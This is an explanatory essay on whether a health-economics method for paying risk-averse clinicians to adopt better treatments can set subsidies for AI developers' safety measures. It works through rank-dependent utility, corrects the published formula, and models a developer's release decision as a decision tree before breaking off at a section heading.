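# Paying AI developers to adopt safer but costlier systems: how far a method from health economics carries over

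## The adoption problem and the terms needed to analyse it

Economists usually judge a new technology by its average results across everyone it affects, but the person who must adopt it may judge it by the costs they would bear or by what could go wrong in the case in front of them. The adoption problem is that the only person able to put an option into use may therefore refuse it, even when it is the best one for society on average. One answer is to pay the adopter, but that leaves open how much to pay and what the adopter must do to earn it.

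Medicine has well-documented examples. In multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system, a new relapse together with new brain lesions is a sign that the current drug is not controlling the disease, and a stronger one may slow the damage. *Decision-making in Multiple Sclerosis* (Saposnik, Sempere and colleagues, 2017) reports that 68.8% of 96 neurologists in Spain left the treatment unchanged despite a relapse and new lesions in at least one of 20 written cases. Under the stricter criteria of the European Medicines Agency, the share was 29.2%. A bad experience with a drug can produce a similar reluctance. Warfarin, a blood thinner, protects people with an irregular heartbeat against stroke but can cause severe bleeding. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) followed 530 physicians in Ontario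 who had seen a patient bleed on the drug. Their odds of prescribing it to other such patients were 21% lower in the 90 days after the bleed than in the 90 days before, although one bleed is very little evidence about how warfarin performs on average.

Smith (2023) points out in *Considering Risk Aversion in Economic Evaluation* that if clinicians keep using standard care after their hospital has bought the better technology, managers have paid for the investment but the health gains are lost.

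In AI the adopter is a developer, and what it refuses is a safety measure. A safety measure is a change to an AI system or its release that lowers expected harm but costs the developer money, slows it down or reduces its sales. The clearest example is longer testing before release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, observed that a developer who delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They added that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as people depicted in sexual images without their consent, so companies may have too little reason to prevent them. External harm is harm that falls on others and that the developer does not pay for. Their account describes incentives in general. It gives no figure comparable to the count of neurologists and names no developer that turned down a particular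 measure.

The two cases also differ in who gains. A clinician who keeps prescribing the old drug is deciding for a patient whose health they have a duty to protect. A developer that skips a test saves its own money while other people bear the risk, and it could do so without being risk-averse. Excessive caution, the usual explanation for the clinician's choice, may therefore not explain the developer's.

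Smith proposed a way to calculate how much money would overcome a clinician's aversion to risk. Writers on AI policy have proposed subsidies for safety work, including tax credits. The two lines of work developed separately. Smith cites health research and decision theory but nothing on AI, and no published study appears to have used the method to set a payment for an AI developer. The open question is which of the method's steps would transfer to that use and which would fail.

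### Costs and benefits on one scale

Answering that question requires terms that come mostly from cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares options by the cost of each extra unit of a good outcome. In health care the usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or its equivalent. A year at half of full quality counts as 0.5 QALYs, so four years in that state count as 2 QALYs.

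Suppose that tablets for a serious illness cost $2,000 and reliably give a patient four years at half quality, or 2 QALYs. An operation costs $12,000 and gives 2.5 QALYs on average. The operation costs $10,000 more and gives 0.5 more QALYs, or $20,000 per extra QALY.

Whether that is good value depends on the threshold, written λ (lambda), which is the most a payer will spend for one more unit of effect. A payer with a threshold of $30,000 per QALY would choose the operation; one with a threshold of $15,000 would choose the tablets. The threshold also lets an analyst express health and cost in the same currency. Green, Heath and Baio (2022), in *BCEA*, a guide to software for these analyses, give the standard formula:

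net monetary benefit = λ × effect − cost

At $30,000 per QALY, the tablets have a net monetary benefit of 30,000 × 2 − 2,000 = $58,000. The operation has a net monetary benefit of 30,000 × 2.5 − 12,000 = $63,000, which is $5,000 more.

The operation's average of 2.5 QALYs comes from three very different results. Analysts set these out in a decision tree, a diagram of the options, their possible outcomes, and the probability and value of each outcome. The operation's branch of the tree might hold these figures:

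| Result of the operation | Probability | QALYs | Net monetary benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery for four years | 0.50 | 4 | $108,000 |
| Four years at half quality | 0.25 | 2 | $48,000 |
| Death during surgery | 0.25 | 0 | −$12,000 |

The expected value of an option is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Here it is 0.5 × 108,000 + 0.25 × 48,000 + 0.25 × (−12,000), which is again $63,000.

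A payer responsible for thousands of patients has good reason to rank options this way, because over so many operations the proportions of recoveries and deaths should be close to those expected. A surgeon with one patient can't rely on averages and faces a one-in-four chance of a death. Smith attributes the split between health policy and bedside practice partly to this difference, since clinicians treat individuals rather than populations. Green and colleagues similarly warn that net monetary benefit assumes a risk-neutral decision maker, which is not always appropriate in health policy, and note that analyses allowing for risk aversion are still uncommon.

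### Two sources of risk aversion

A risk-neutral person values a gamble at its expected value. A risk-averse person values it at less, and a risk-seeking person at more. A coin flip that pays €400 or nothing has an expected value of €200. Someone who would swap the flip for a certain €100 is risk-averse, but could have arrived at that figure in two different ways.

One is that each extra euro is worth less to a person the more money they have. Suppose someone has no savings and their satisfaction from money grows with its square root, so that €400 brings 20 units of satisfaction and €100 brings 10. The flip offers 20 units or none, which averages 10, so it is worth as much to them as a guaranteed €100. Expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of decision-making, explains all risk aversion this way. It holds that a rational person maximises average satisfaction ("utility") and is cautious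 only because each extra euro adds less of it.

Risk aversion can also come from giving extra weight to bad outcomes. A second person enjoys every euro as much as the last but gives the winning half of the coin flip a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the flip is also worth 0.25 × 400 = €100 to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the contrast with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one certain cup to an even chance of none or two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants a guaranteed minimum.

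If both gamblers have €10,000 in savings, the first now values the flip at about €199, because the square-root curve is almost straight over such a short range, while the second still values it at €100. Diminishing value of money should therefore matter little to a rich organisation facing small stakes, whereas extra weight on bad outcomes can persist at any level of wealth. The encyclopedia reports a similar result proved by the economist Matthew Rabin. If someone maximises expected utility and would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so diminishing value alone is a poor explanation of everyday caution over modest amounts.

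Neither form of risk aversion explains the Spanish neurologists very well. Saposnik and colleagues presented them with the same €400 gamble, and on average they would accept a certain €200 in its place, exactly its expected value. Their general willingness to take risks, measured by a survey, showed no association with leaving treatment unchanged. The strongest predictor was aversion to ambiguity, a dislike of gambles whose probabilities are unknown. Among the neurologists most averse to ambiguity over money, 86.4% left treatment unchanged in at least one case, against 63.5% of the rest. With other factors held constant, their odds of doing so were about seven times as high, though with so few participants the plausible range was 1.4 to 39. A similar test about patients' survival, however, showed no clear association.

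Other evidence does point to risk aversion among medical people. *Looking inside the lab*, a review of economic experiments in health care, covers an experiment in which medical students were more risk-averse than other students, and more so in decisions about health than about money. But even in medicine, a refusal to adopt does not by itself prove risk aversion.

### Weighting outcomes by their rank

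Economists have long tried to model the extra weight that people give to bad outcomes. Early attempts adjusted the probability of each outcome separately, so a person following the rule could prefer an option that was plainly worse. Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, avoided this with what economists now call rank-dependent utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank from worst to best. The philosopher Lara Buchak later developed risk-weighted expected utility, which she summarises in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017). Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that the mathematics is the same. Quiggin's theory describes how people choose, while Buchak argues that choosing in this way is rational.

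The calculation begins with the worst outcome, since the decision maker is sure of getting at least that. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight for the chance of doing at least that well. With three outcomes:

risk-weighted value = worst + (middle − worst) × r(chance of at least middle) + (best − middle) × r(chance of best)

The weighting function r turns a probability into a weight. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A convex function, one that curves upwards, such as r(p) = p², represents risk aversion, because the less likely an improvement is, the less weight it gets relative to its probability. A function that curves the other way, such as the square root of p, represents risk-seeking.

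Now let the surgeon have r(p) = p². The worst result of the operation is worth −$12,000. The chance of doing at least as well as the middle result is 0.75, with a weight of 0.5625, and the chance of the best result is 0.5, with a weight of 0.25:

−12,000 + 60,000 × 0.5625 + 60,000 × 0.25 = $36,750

The tablets give a certain $58,000, so the surgeon stays with them, despite agreeing with the payer about every probability, cost and QALY in the tree. We can also read the same calculation as putting weights on the three results: 0.25 on full recovery, 0.3125 on the middle result and 0.4375 on death. These weights add up to 1, as the probabilities do, but the weight on death is well above the 25% probability the surgeon gives it.

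Buchak's own example is a choice between a risky start-up and a dull, stable job worth 4 units of utility. The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01. Its risk-weighted expected utility is 3.10 for someone with r(p) = p² and 4.88 for someone with r(p) = √p. Her units already account for any diminishing value of money. The surgeon's calculation doesn't, because it is in dollars. To include both forms of risk aversion, an analyst would convert each dollar figure into utility before applying the weights.

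The best-known argument for a separate weighting function comes from a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.11 times the utility of $1 million to exceed 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and the second requires the reverse. No curve for the value of money can meet both conditions, but adding a convex weighting function can account for both preferences.

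In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2015) defends expected utility by arguing that it can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. One way is to describe outcomes more fully, so that the outcome of passing up a guaranteed million and ending up with nothing includes regret. Critics also object that people who weight outcomes by rank may make plans they later abandon, or turn down free information. Someone designing a payment can set most of this dispute aside, because the surgeon declines the operation whether or not declining is rational.

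The shape of r matters more to the designer, since p² is only a convenient illustration. With r(p) = p^1.1, the surgeon would operate. With p^1.2, the operation is worth about $1,400 less to the surgeon than the tablets, and with p² it is worth $21,250 less. Two surgeons with these last two functions would read the same tree and make the same choice, but a payment meant to close the gap would have to be about fifteen times as large for the surgeon with p².

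## How the health-economics method turns risk aversion into a payment

Smith's method starts from a hospital where managers decide what to buy and clinicians decide what to use. Smith treats the managers' view, which is based on expected values, as correct and asks what payment would persuade a risk-averse clinician to accept it.

### From the tree to the payment

The analyst first converts every end point of the tree into net monetary benefit, using the hospital's threshold λ. The analyst then reduces each option to a single lottery, a list of its final results with the overall probability of each. For example, if three-quarters of patients survive an operation and two-thirds of the survivors recover fully, full recovery has a probability of 0.5 in the lottery.

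This reduction doesn't change an expected value, but it can make a large difference when outcomes carry weights that depend on rank. The surgeon with r(p) = p² valued the operation at $36,750 when all three results went into one calculation. Suppose the tree first divides patients into the half who recover fully and the half who don't, then divides the second group evenly between half quality of life and death. If we apply the weights at each division, the second group is worth −12,000 + 60,000 × 0.25 = $3,000, and the operation is worth 3,000 + 105,000 × 0.25 = $29,250. Every result has the same overall probability as before, so the surgeon's valuation has fallen by $7,500 only because the tree has a different layout.

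Smith avoids this by following Sarin and Wakker (1998). Their paper, *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, shows that a person who weights outcomes by rank can decide consistently over a sequence of decisions only if they depart from expected utility in at most one stage. A single lottery has only one stage, so it meets this condition.

The reduction leaves out the order of events, which can matter to a decision. A doctor who will stop a drug after one bad scan takes a smaller risk than one who will continue regardless. To keep that difference, the analyst has to treat each complete plan (such as "start the drug, stop after a bad scan") as a separate option with its own lottery.

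The analyst then applies a weighting function to each lottery. Smith uses one from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, a revision of the two psychologists' well-known account of how people choose between gambles:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) controls how much the weights differ from the probabilities. At γ = 1 they are the same. As γ falls below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and moderate or large ones get too little. At γ = 0.61, for example, a 10% chance has a weight of about 0.19 and a 75% chance about 0.57.

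With weights in place, the analyst varies λ. A higher λ makes health count for more relative to cost, which favours the more effective option, so a decision maker usually switches from the old option to the new one at some value of λ. Smith finds this switching threshold both for someone who goes by expected values, such as the manager (λ_EV), and for the clinician, whose valuation is rank-dependent (λ_RD). If the hospital's λ lies between the two, the manager wants the new technology and the clinician doesn't.

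Smith calls the distance between the thresholds the compensating threshold:

ε = λ_RD − λ_EV

The payment is ε multiplied by the weighted effects of the new technology. The clinician would adopt the technology if each QALY were worth ε more to them, so under this method the hospital should add ε for each QALY.

### The surgery example

Smith illustrates the method with a choice between surgery and medical care, each of which can have a good, an intermediate or a bad result. The illustration sets γ at 0.25 and λ at 1,000. The following inputs reproduce all the weights and valuations that Smith published for that case:

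| Result | QALYs | Chance with surgery | Cost with surgery | Chance with medical care | Cost with medical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20 | 0.35 | 1,500 | 0.10 | 1,300 |
| Intermediate | 15 | 0.40 | 1,700 | 0.40 | 1,500 |
| Bad | 10 | 0.25 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 1,800 |

The rest of the arithmetic in this section is recalculated from these inputs, and only the figures identified as Smith's come from Smith's paper.

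On average, surgery yields 15.5 QALYs and costs 1,705, while medical care yields 13 QALYs and costs 1,630. Surgery costs 75 more for 2.5 extra QALYs, so λ_EV is 30. At λ = 1,000, the expected net monetary benefit is 13,795 for surgery and 11,370 for medical care, so the hospital loses 2,425 each time a clinician declines to operate. Green and colleagues value incomplete uptake as the average of the options' expected utilities, weighted by the share of patients who receive each. If 40% of patients stayed on medical care, the hospital would therefore lose an average of 970 per patient.

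The clinician's weights give a different picture:

| | Surgery | Medical care |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the good result | 0.0996 | 0.1009 |
| Weight on the intermediate result | 0.0298 | 0.0042 |
| Weight on the bad result | 0.8706 | 0.8949 |
| Weighted effect (QALYs) | 11.145 | 11.030 |
| Weighted cost | 1,941 | 1,748 |
| Risk-weighted value at λ = 1,000 | 9,203.5 | 9,282.0 |

The clinician prefers medical care, but only by 78.5. The weighted costs differ by 193.0 and the weighted effects by 0.1145 QALYs, so λ_RD is 193.0 / 0.1145, or about 1,685. That makes ε about 1,655. Smith's formula multiplies ε by surgery's weighted effect of 11.145 QALYs, which gives a payment of about 18,450.

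This is about 235 times the gap that the payment has to close, and more than the surgery's entire expected net benefit. A hospital that paid it would be left with a net benefit of about −4,650 per operation, when medical care would have given it 11,370 at no extra cost.

### The correct minimum payment

Suppose that the hospital offers the clinician a certain sum for choosing surgery, whatever happens to the patient. Each of surgery's three results is now better by that sum. In the rank-weighted formula the worst outcome rises by the full amount and the steps up from it stay the same size, so the risk-weighted value also rises by exactly that amount. The minimum payment is therefore the gap itself:

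minimum payment = risk-weighted value of the old option − risk-weighted value of the new one

We can also write it in terms of the thresholds. A risk-weighted value is λ times the weighted effect, minus the weighted cost, and the two options are level when λ = λ_RD. Hence:

minimum payment = (λ_RD − λ) × (weighted effect of the new option − weighted effect of the old option)

For the surgery, this is (1,685 − 1,000) × 0.1145, or 78.5, as expected. If λ is at or above λ_RD, the clinician needs no payment.

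Smith's formula has two errors. It multiplies by all 11.145 of surgery's weighted QALYs, although the clinician could get 11.030 of them from medical care. It also measures the distance to λ_RD from λ_EV (30) instead of from the hospital's actual threshold (1,000). Correcting only the effects would lower the payment to about 190, while correcting only the threshold would lower it to about 7,640. Starting from λ_EV would be right only for a hospital whose threshold was 30, but that hospital would be indifferent between the two treatments and so would gain nothing from paying.

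The most the hospital should pay is its expected gain from the switch, which is (1,000 − 30) × 2.5 = 2,425. It would keep nearly all of this after paying 78.5. If the threshold λ is below 30, medical care is better on average. Between 30 and about 102.5, surgery is better and a payment would persuade the clinician to operate, but the payment needed is more than the hospital would gain, so the hospital does best not to pay. Payment is worthwhile from about 102.5 up to 1,685, above which the clinician operates anyway.

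The version with thresholds assumes that the outcomes keep the same order from worst to best as λ changes. They do in Smith's example, because the healthiest patients are also the cheapest. But if the best health result were also the most expensive, it might rank last at a low λ and first at a high one. The weights would then change with λ, and λ_RD would no longer be a simple ratio. The gap in risk-weighted values at the hospital's own λ is correct in either case, so a designer can leave out the switching thresholds.

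The calculation also assumes that the clinician values each extra unit of money equally over the sums involved, and that they give a unit of their own pay the same weight as a unit of the hospital's costs, or of the patient's health when converted to money at the hospital's λ. These are strong assumptions. A clinician who cares a great deal about the patient and little about money will need a larger payment, and one who is indifferent to the hospital's budget may need none. The calculation applies only to a fixed payment, since one that depended on the outcome would also change the steps between outcomes.

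Smith's basic idea still holds. If clinicians decline an efficient technology because of how they weight its outcomes, a guaranteed payment equal to the gap in risk-weighted value will make them indifferent, and a slightly larger one will persuade them to adopt it. But the published formula should not be used to calculate that payment.

Smith concedes that the scheme could pay more than necessary. Even the right formula wouldn't fully solve this problem, because clinicians need different amounts. The two surgeons in the earlier example needed about $1,400 and $21,250 to perform the same operation. A hospital that wanted both to operate but couldn't tell them apart would have to offer each the larger sum, nearly $20,000 more than the less cautious surgeon needs.

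### Other errors in the published version

Smith applies the weighting function differently in the main text and the appendix. The main text weights the probability of each outcome separately, the approach that Quiggin's theory replaced, while the appendix weights the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. Tversky and Kahneman also moved from separate to cumulative weights in their own theory.

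With Smith's numbers, weighting surgery's three probabilities separately at γ = 0.25 gives weights of about 0.100, 0.101 and 0.098, which add up to only 0.30. Surgery would then be worth about 3,970 to the clinician, even though its worst possible result is worth 8,000. The published valuation of 9,203.5 comes from the cumulative weights, so anyone reproducing the example has to follow the appendix.

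Another table in the paper compares the two treatments at thresholds from 0 to 5,000, and its expected values contradict the earlier ones. At λ = 1,000, surgery has a value of 345 and medical care −30, compared with 13,795 and 11,370 in Smith's first table. The rates at which the values rise with λ imply 1.55 QALYs for surgery and 1.3 for medical care, exactly a tenth of the original numbers. The average costs have also changed, to 1,205 and 1,330. Surgery is now cheaper as well as more effective, so a manager would choose it at any threshold, and there is no positive λ_EV from which to measure ε. The risk-weighted values in the same table still use the original effects and costs.

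The column for ε has a more serious problem. Smith's definition makes ε one number for the whole example, but in the table it varies with λ. It is zero at thresholds of 0, 1,000 and 2,000, then 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 in the next three rows. The clinician in the table refuses surgery at 0 and 1,000 and accepts it from 2,000 upwards. A hospital that used this column would offer nothing to a clinician who refused surgery and would pay only a clinician who already accepted it.

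Smith also proposes a "rank dependent value of perfect information". The ordinary version, the expected value of perfect information, is the average result if the decision maker always learned the truth before choosing, minus the expected value of the best choice without that knowledge. Green and colleagues describe it as the economic cost of uncertainty, and it is the most that further research could be worth to the payer. Smith's version subtracts a weighted value from an unweighted one, so it mixes the benefit of knowing more with the clinician's dislike of risk.

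If surgery were the only treatment available, information could not change the decision and so would have no value for that decision. Subtracting the clinician's valuation from the expected value would still give 13,795 − 9,203.5, or about 4,590. A consistent measure would apply the clinician's weights to both terms.

### How much depends on the weighting function

The parameter value in the example, γ = 0.25, is also a problem. A weighting function should never fall as the probability rises, because nobody should prefer a smaller chance of a prize to a larger chance of the same prize. Ingersoll (2008), in *Non‐Monotonicity of the Tversky‐Kahneman Probability‐Weighting Function*, pointed out that Tversky and Kahneman's function breaks this rule for some parameter values. Some outcomes can then have negative weights, and a person who followed the function could choose an option that is worse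 in every respect. *Optimal Investment with Transaction Costs under Cumulative Prospect Theory in Discrete Time* (2015) reports that the function may fail to increase when γ is 0.25 or less, and that later work found that it always increases when γ is at least 0.28.

The fault is visible in Smith's published weights. Surgery's 35% chance of a good result has a weight of 0.0996, while medical care's 10% chance of the same result has a slightly higher weight, 0.1009. With these weights, Smith's clinician would choose a 10% chance of full health over a 35% chance if those were the only options.

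This matters because surgery is otherwise very hard to refuse. Both treatments lead to the same three states of health, but surgery raises the chance of the good one from 10% to 35%, and the chance of at least the intermediate one from 50% to 75%. Its only drawback is that it costs 200 more whatever the result. At λ = 1,000, moving from intermediate to good is worth 5,200 and moving from bad to intermediate is worth 5,300, so for a clinician who gave even modest weight to the better odds, the gain would easily exceed the extra 200. With γ = 0.25, the better chance of at least an intermediate result adds 128.5 to surgery's value, but the better chance of a good result subtracts 7, when it should also add value. The total of 121.5 is 78.5 less than the extra cost.

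A small increase in γ changes the clinician's mind:

| γ | Weighted effect of surgery | Weighted effect of medical care | λ_RD | Minimum payment at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.14 | 11.03 | 1,685 | 78.5 |
| 0.28 | 11.51 | 11.32 | 985 | none |
| 0.50 | 13.83 | 12.76 | 135 | none |
| 0.61 | 14.56 | 13.03 | 81 | none |
| 1.00 | 15.50 | 13.00 | 30 | none |

By the time γ reaches 0.28, where the function always increases, λ_RD has dropped just below the hospital's threshold and the clinician operates without being paid. The case for compensation in Smith's example therefore depends on a part of the parameter range where the function may not make sense. *Optimal Investment with Transaction Costs* also gives an alternative function, by the economist Drazen Prelec, which rises throughout:

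w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

With the same γ of 0.25, this simplest form gives a λ_RD of about 215, so the clinician would again need no payment at λ = 1,000.

An extremely cautious clinician could still refuse the surgery. Someone who looked only at the worst case would refuse, because the bad result is worth 8,000 with surgery and 8,200 with medical care. With a weighting function of the form r(p) = p^k, a clinician would refuse only if the exponent k were above 11. The surgeon in the earlier example had an exponent of 2.

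The table's figure of 0.61 is the median Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gambles over gains. Their subjects were 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and certain sums of money. With γ = 0.61, λ_RD is about 81, and at λ = 1,000 the clinician prefers surgery by about 1,405.

The 0.61 clinician is not consistently risk-averse, either. They value surgery at about 12,800, well below its expected value of 13,795. But they value medical care at about 11,400, slightly above its expected value of 11,370, because they give the 10% chance of a good result a weight of nearly 0.19. The students behaved similarly. All 25 were mostly risk-averse when they had at least an even chance of winning, but when the chance was 10% or less, 78% of their choices were risk-seeking. Smith's function therefore includes some attraction to unlikely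 good results along with the aversion to bad ones. A convex function such as p² would better represent clinicians who are cautious throughout.

Other research gives no single value of γ that a hospital could adopt. *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, by Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, collected 812 estimates from 166 papers. Their averages fit the general pattern Tversky and Kahneman described, but they vary widely from study to study, and much of that variation is unexplained.

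A hospital also can't safely assume that a person is equally cautious in all situations. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, how students treated likely gains had almost no relation to how they treated unlikely losses, with an average correlation of about 0.05 for comparisons of this kind. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there was no general trait of risk aversion. A test in which doctors gamble for money may therefore be a poor guide to how they treat patients.

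### Are clinicians risk-averse?

The most direct evidence on medical choices comes from *Risk attitudes in medical decisions for others* (Arrieta, Garcia Prado and colleagues, 2017), which asked 257 students at the University of Valencia to play the part of a physician. About two-thirds were studying a health subject, but only 62 were medical students. Each student went down a list of 11 choices between a safer treatment and a riskier one. Both treatments had a good and a bad possible result, but the riskier treatment's good result was better and its bad result was worse. The chance of the good result rose from zero to 100% down the list, and the row at which a student switched to the riskier treatment indicated how risk-averse they were.

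Nearly all the students were risk-averse, with an average coefficient of 1.56 on a scale where zero is risk-neutral. To someone with that coefficient, an even chance of 10 or 40 years of life is worth the same as about 17.5 certain years, even though the gamble averages 25 years. The students were even more risk-averse when the outcome was hours of pain relief after surgery.

Students on health courses were more risk-averse than the others, by about 0.31. This supports the idea that medical people are unusually cautious, but the difference was negligible in one of the two versions of the list. The version also affected average risk aversion, which was 1.72 in one and 1.43 in the other.

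For half of the students, the choices could send real money to a charity that provides health care in India. Their risk-aversion coefficients were about 0.38 lower than the other students'. If real consequences reduce caution, hypothetical questions could lead a hospital to overestimate the payment it needs. The experiment doesn't show whether this holds for practising doctors, because none took part and the money went to a charity rather than to the patients in the questions.

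This evidence also doesn't fit Smith's method. Arrieta and colleagues assumed that people maximise expected utility, so their coefficient of 1.56 describes how quickly extra health loses its value. It contains no information about probability weights, so an analyst can't convert it into a value of γ. Diminishing value of health wouldn't explain the refusal in Smith's example anyway, because surgery gives the patient a better chance of reaching every level of health. A clinician who cared only about health would choose surgery however risk-averse they were in this sense.

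Studies of qualified physicians are broader but weaker. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 20 studies covering 6,810 physicians. Five of the studies looked at tolerance of risk or ambiguity. The review found overconfidence or a low tolerance of risk or ambiguity in 50–70% of participants. Because that range covers several different traits, it does not show how many physicians were risk-averse. The review rated 12 of the 20 studies as low quality, and 14 of the 20 used written cases instead of real ones.

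The review's evidence is also unclear on whether caution changes what doctors do. Two of its studies, one of infants with a lung infection and one of heart patients, found no link between doctors' decisions to admit patients to hospital and traits such as risk aversion. In another study, doctors who were less averse to uncertainty ordered more unnecessary screening for prostate cancer. These results fit with the finding that the Spanish neurologists' general willingness to take risks did not predict whether they changed a patient's drug.

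Students may not be good stand-ins for doctors. *Assessing risk attitudes among physicians, medical students, and non-medical students* found that physicians were less risk-averse over money than either group of students. This makes it risky to set doctors' payments from students' answers, though it doesn't contradict the Valencia experiment, where the choices concerned other people's health.

None of these studies estimates a weighting function for practising clinicians. A hospital that wanted to use the corrected formula would have to estimate one itself, using decisions about treatment. The estimate would need to be precise, because in Smith's example the difference between a γ of 0.25 and one of 0.28 is enough to remove the need for any payment.

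## Describing an AI developer's choice as a decision tree

The hospital analyst in Smith's method starts with a nearly complete decision tree. The clinician chooses between two treatments, and most of the probabilities come from medical studies. Someone designing a subsidy for AI safety would first have to work out who chooses, what the options are and who gains or loses from each outcome, and good figures exist for only some of this.

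### Who decides, and between which options

The method values outcomes from one decision maker's point of view. But in a large AI company, the board may approve the safety policy, the chief executive may set the launch date, and a release team may judge whether test results are good enough. For example, OpenAI's precautions for its GPT-6 Astra model include an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This evaluation takes place before even the company's own staff can use the model.

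Formal control can be just as divided. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees sided with them. A payment that pleases stockholders might not sway a trustee, and might matter less to a release manager than a bonus for launching on time. The designer should therefore model whoever can stop a release, and check that the money would reach a budget that person cares about.

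The next entries in the tree are the safety measure and what the developer would do without it. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it sent almost all questions about biology to a weaker model because it could not yet reliably separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) compares this broad filter with holding the model back, which would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The filter probably made the company money compared with a delay, but it probably reduced its sales compared with a release with no filter. A subsidy for the filter would make sense only if the developer would otherwise have released the model without it.

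The tree also needs a time period and a definition of the event to avoid. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the chance of harm is low for most single interactions with an AI system but much higher for a year of them. Suppose that each of 20 million conversations in a year has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in the year is then about 2%, so a designer who confused the two figures would be wrong by a factor of about 20 million.

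A designer could borrow a legal definition of the event. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This strict definition leaves out most of the harm that AI already does, such as fraud against individuals, so a measure aimed at fraud would need a different one.

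### Two accounts instead of one

Smith's model uses one set of net monetary benefits for both the manager and the clinician, because Smith assumes that the clinician cares about the same health and costs as the hospital.

A decision tree for an AI developer's choice needs to list the developer's profits separately from everyone else's gains and losses. The profits help to predict what the developer will do, and the two together show what would be best for society. Predicting the developer's choice from a combined total would mean assuming that it takes as much care to avoid a $2 billion harm to strangers as a $2 billion loss of its own.

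*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives several reasons why that is unlikely. A developer may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for all the harm it may be liable for. It may expect the government to rescue it after a disaster, and competition may push it to spend less on safety. Trout also thinks founders in a young industry tend to be overconfident. If so, the developer may estimate a lower chance of an incident than the designer does. The designer would then need the developer's estimate to predict the developer's choice, and a more neutral estimate to value the harm.

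Companies may still give other people's interests some weight. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. This duty doesn't specify how much profit the company should give up to prevent a dollar of harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company's filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. But such filings exist to inform investors, so their emphasis is weak evidence of how a company makes decisions.

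Legal liability counts as a cost to the developer, and it can be much smaller than the harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives an illustrative estimate for a platform with 1,000 daily users who each make about ten queries a day: around $10,000 a year, or roughly a quarter of a cent per query. The calculation uses damages awarded in the United States, so it estimates what the platform might have to pay rather than what the injured people lost.

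The second account should also include benefits. If a delay keeps a useful model from its users, they lose whatever it was worth to them beyond the price. The price is a cost to users and income to the developer, so it cancels out when the designer adds the two accounts. If customers move to a rival during the delay, some of the developer's lost profit becomes the rival's gain, so society loses less than the developer does.

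### An invented example

Suppose that a developer has a new model ready. It can release the model now, or it can spend three more months testing it and add a filter against dangerous requests. The tree covers one year, and an incident is an event in that year that costs other people $2 billion. For simplicity, users benefit equally from both versions. All amounts are in millions of US dollars:

| Option | Result | Probability | Developer's profit | Cost to others |
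|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | Normal sales | 0.98 | 90 | 0 |
| Release now | Incident | 0.02 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Safer version | Strong sales | 0.60 | 100 | 0 |
| Safer version | Weak sales | 0.30 | 70 | 0 |
| Safer version | Commercial failure | 0.095 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer version | Incident | 0.005 | 0 | 2,000 |

The safer version might sell well because businesses trust it, or poorly because the filter annoys customers. It might fail completely if a rival launches a better model during the three months of testing. After an incident, the developer withdraws the model and makes no profit, but pays none of the 2,000.

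The expected profit from releasing now is 0.98 × 90 = 88.2. For the safer version it is 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 81, which is 7.2 less.

The developer earns nothing after either a commercial failure or an incident, so it has no financial reason to distinguish them. The safer version has a 10% chance of making no profit, compared with 2% for releasing now. The version that is safer for the public is therefore financially riskier for the developer. The designer still has to keep the two outcomes separate because only an incident harms other people.

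### What safety measures cost

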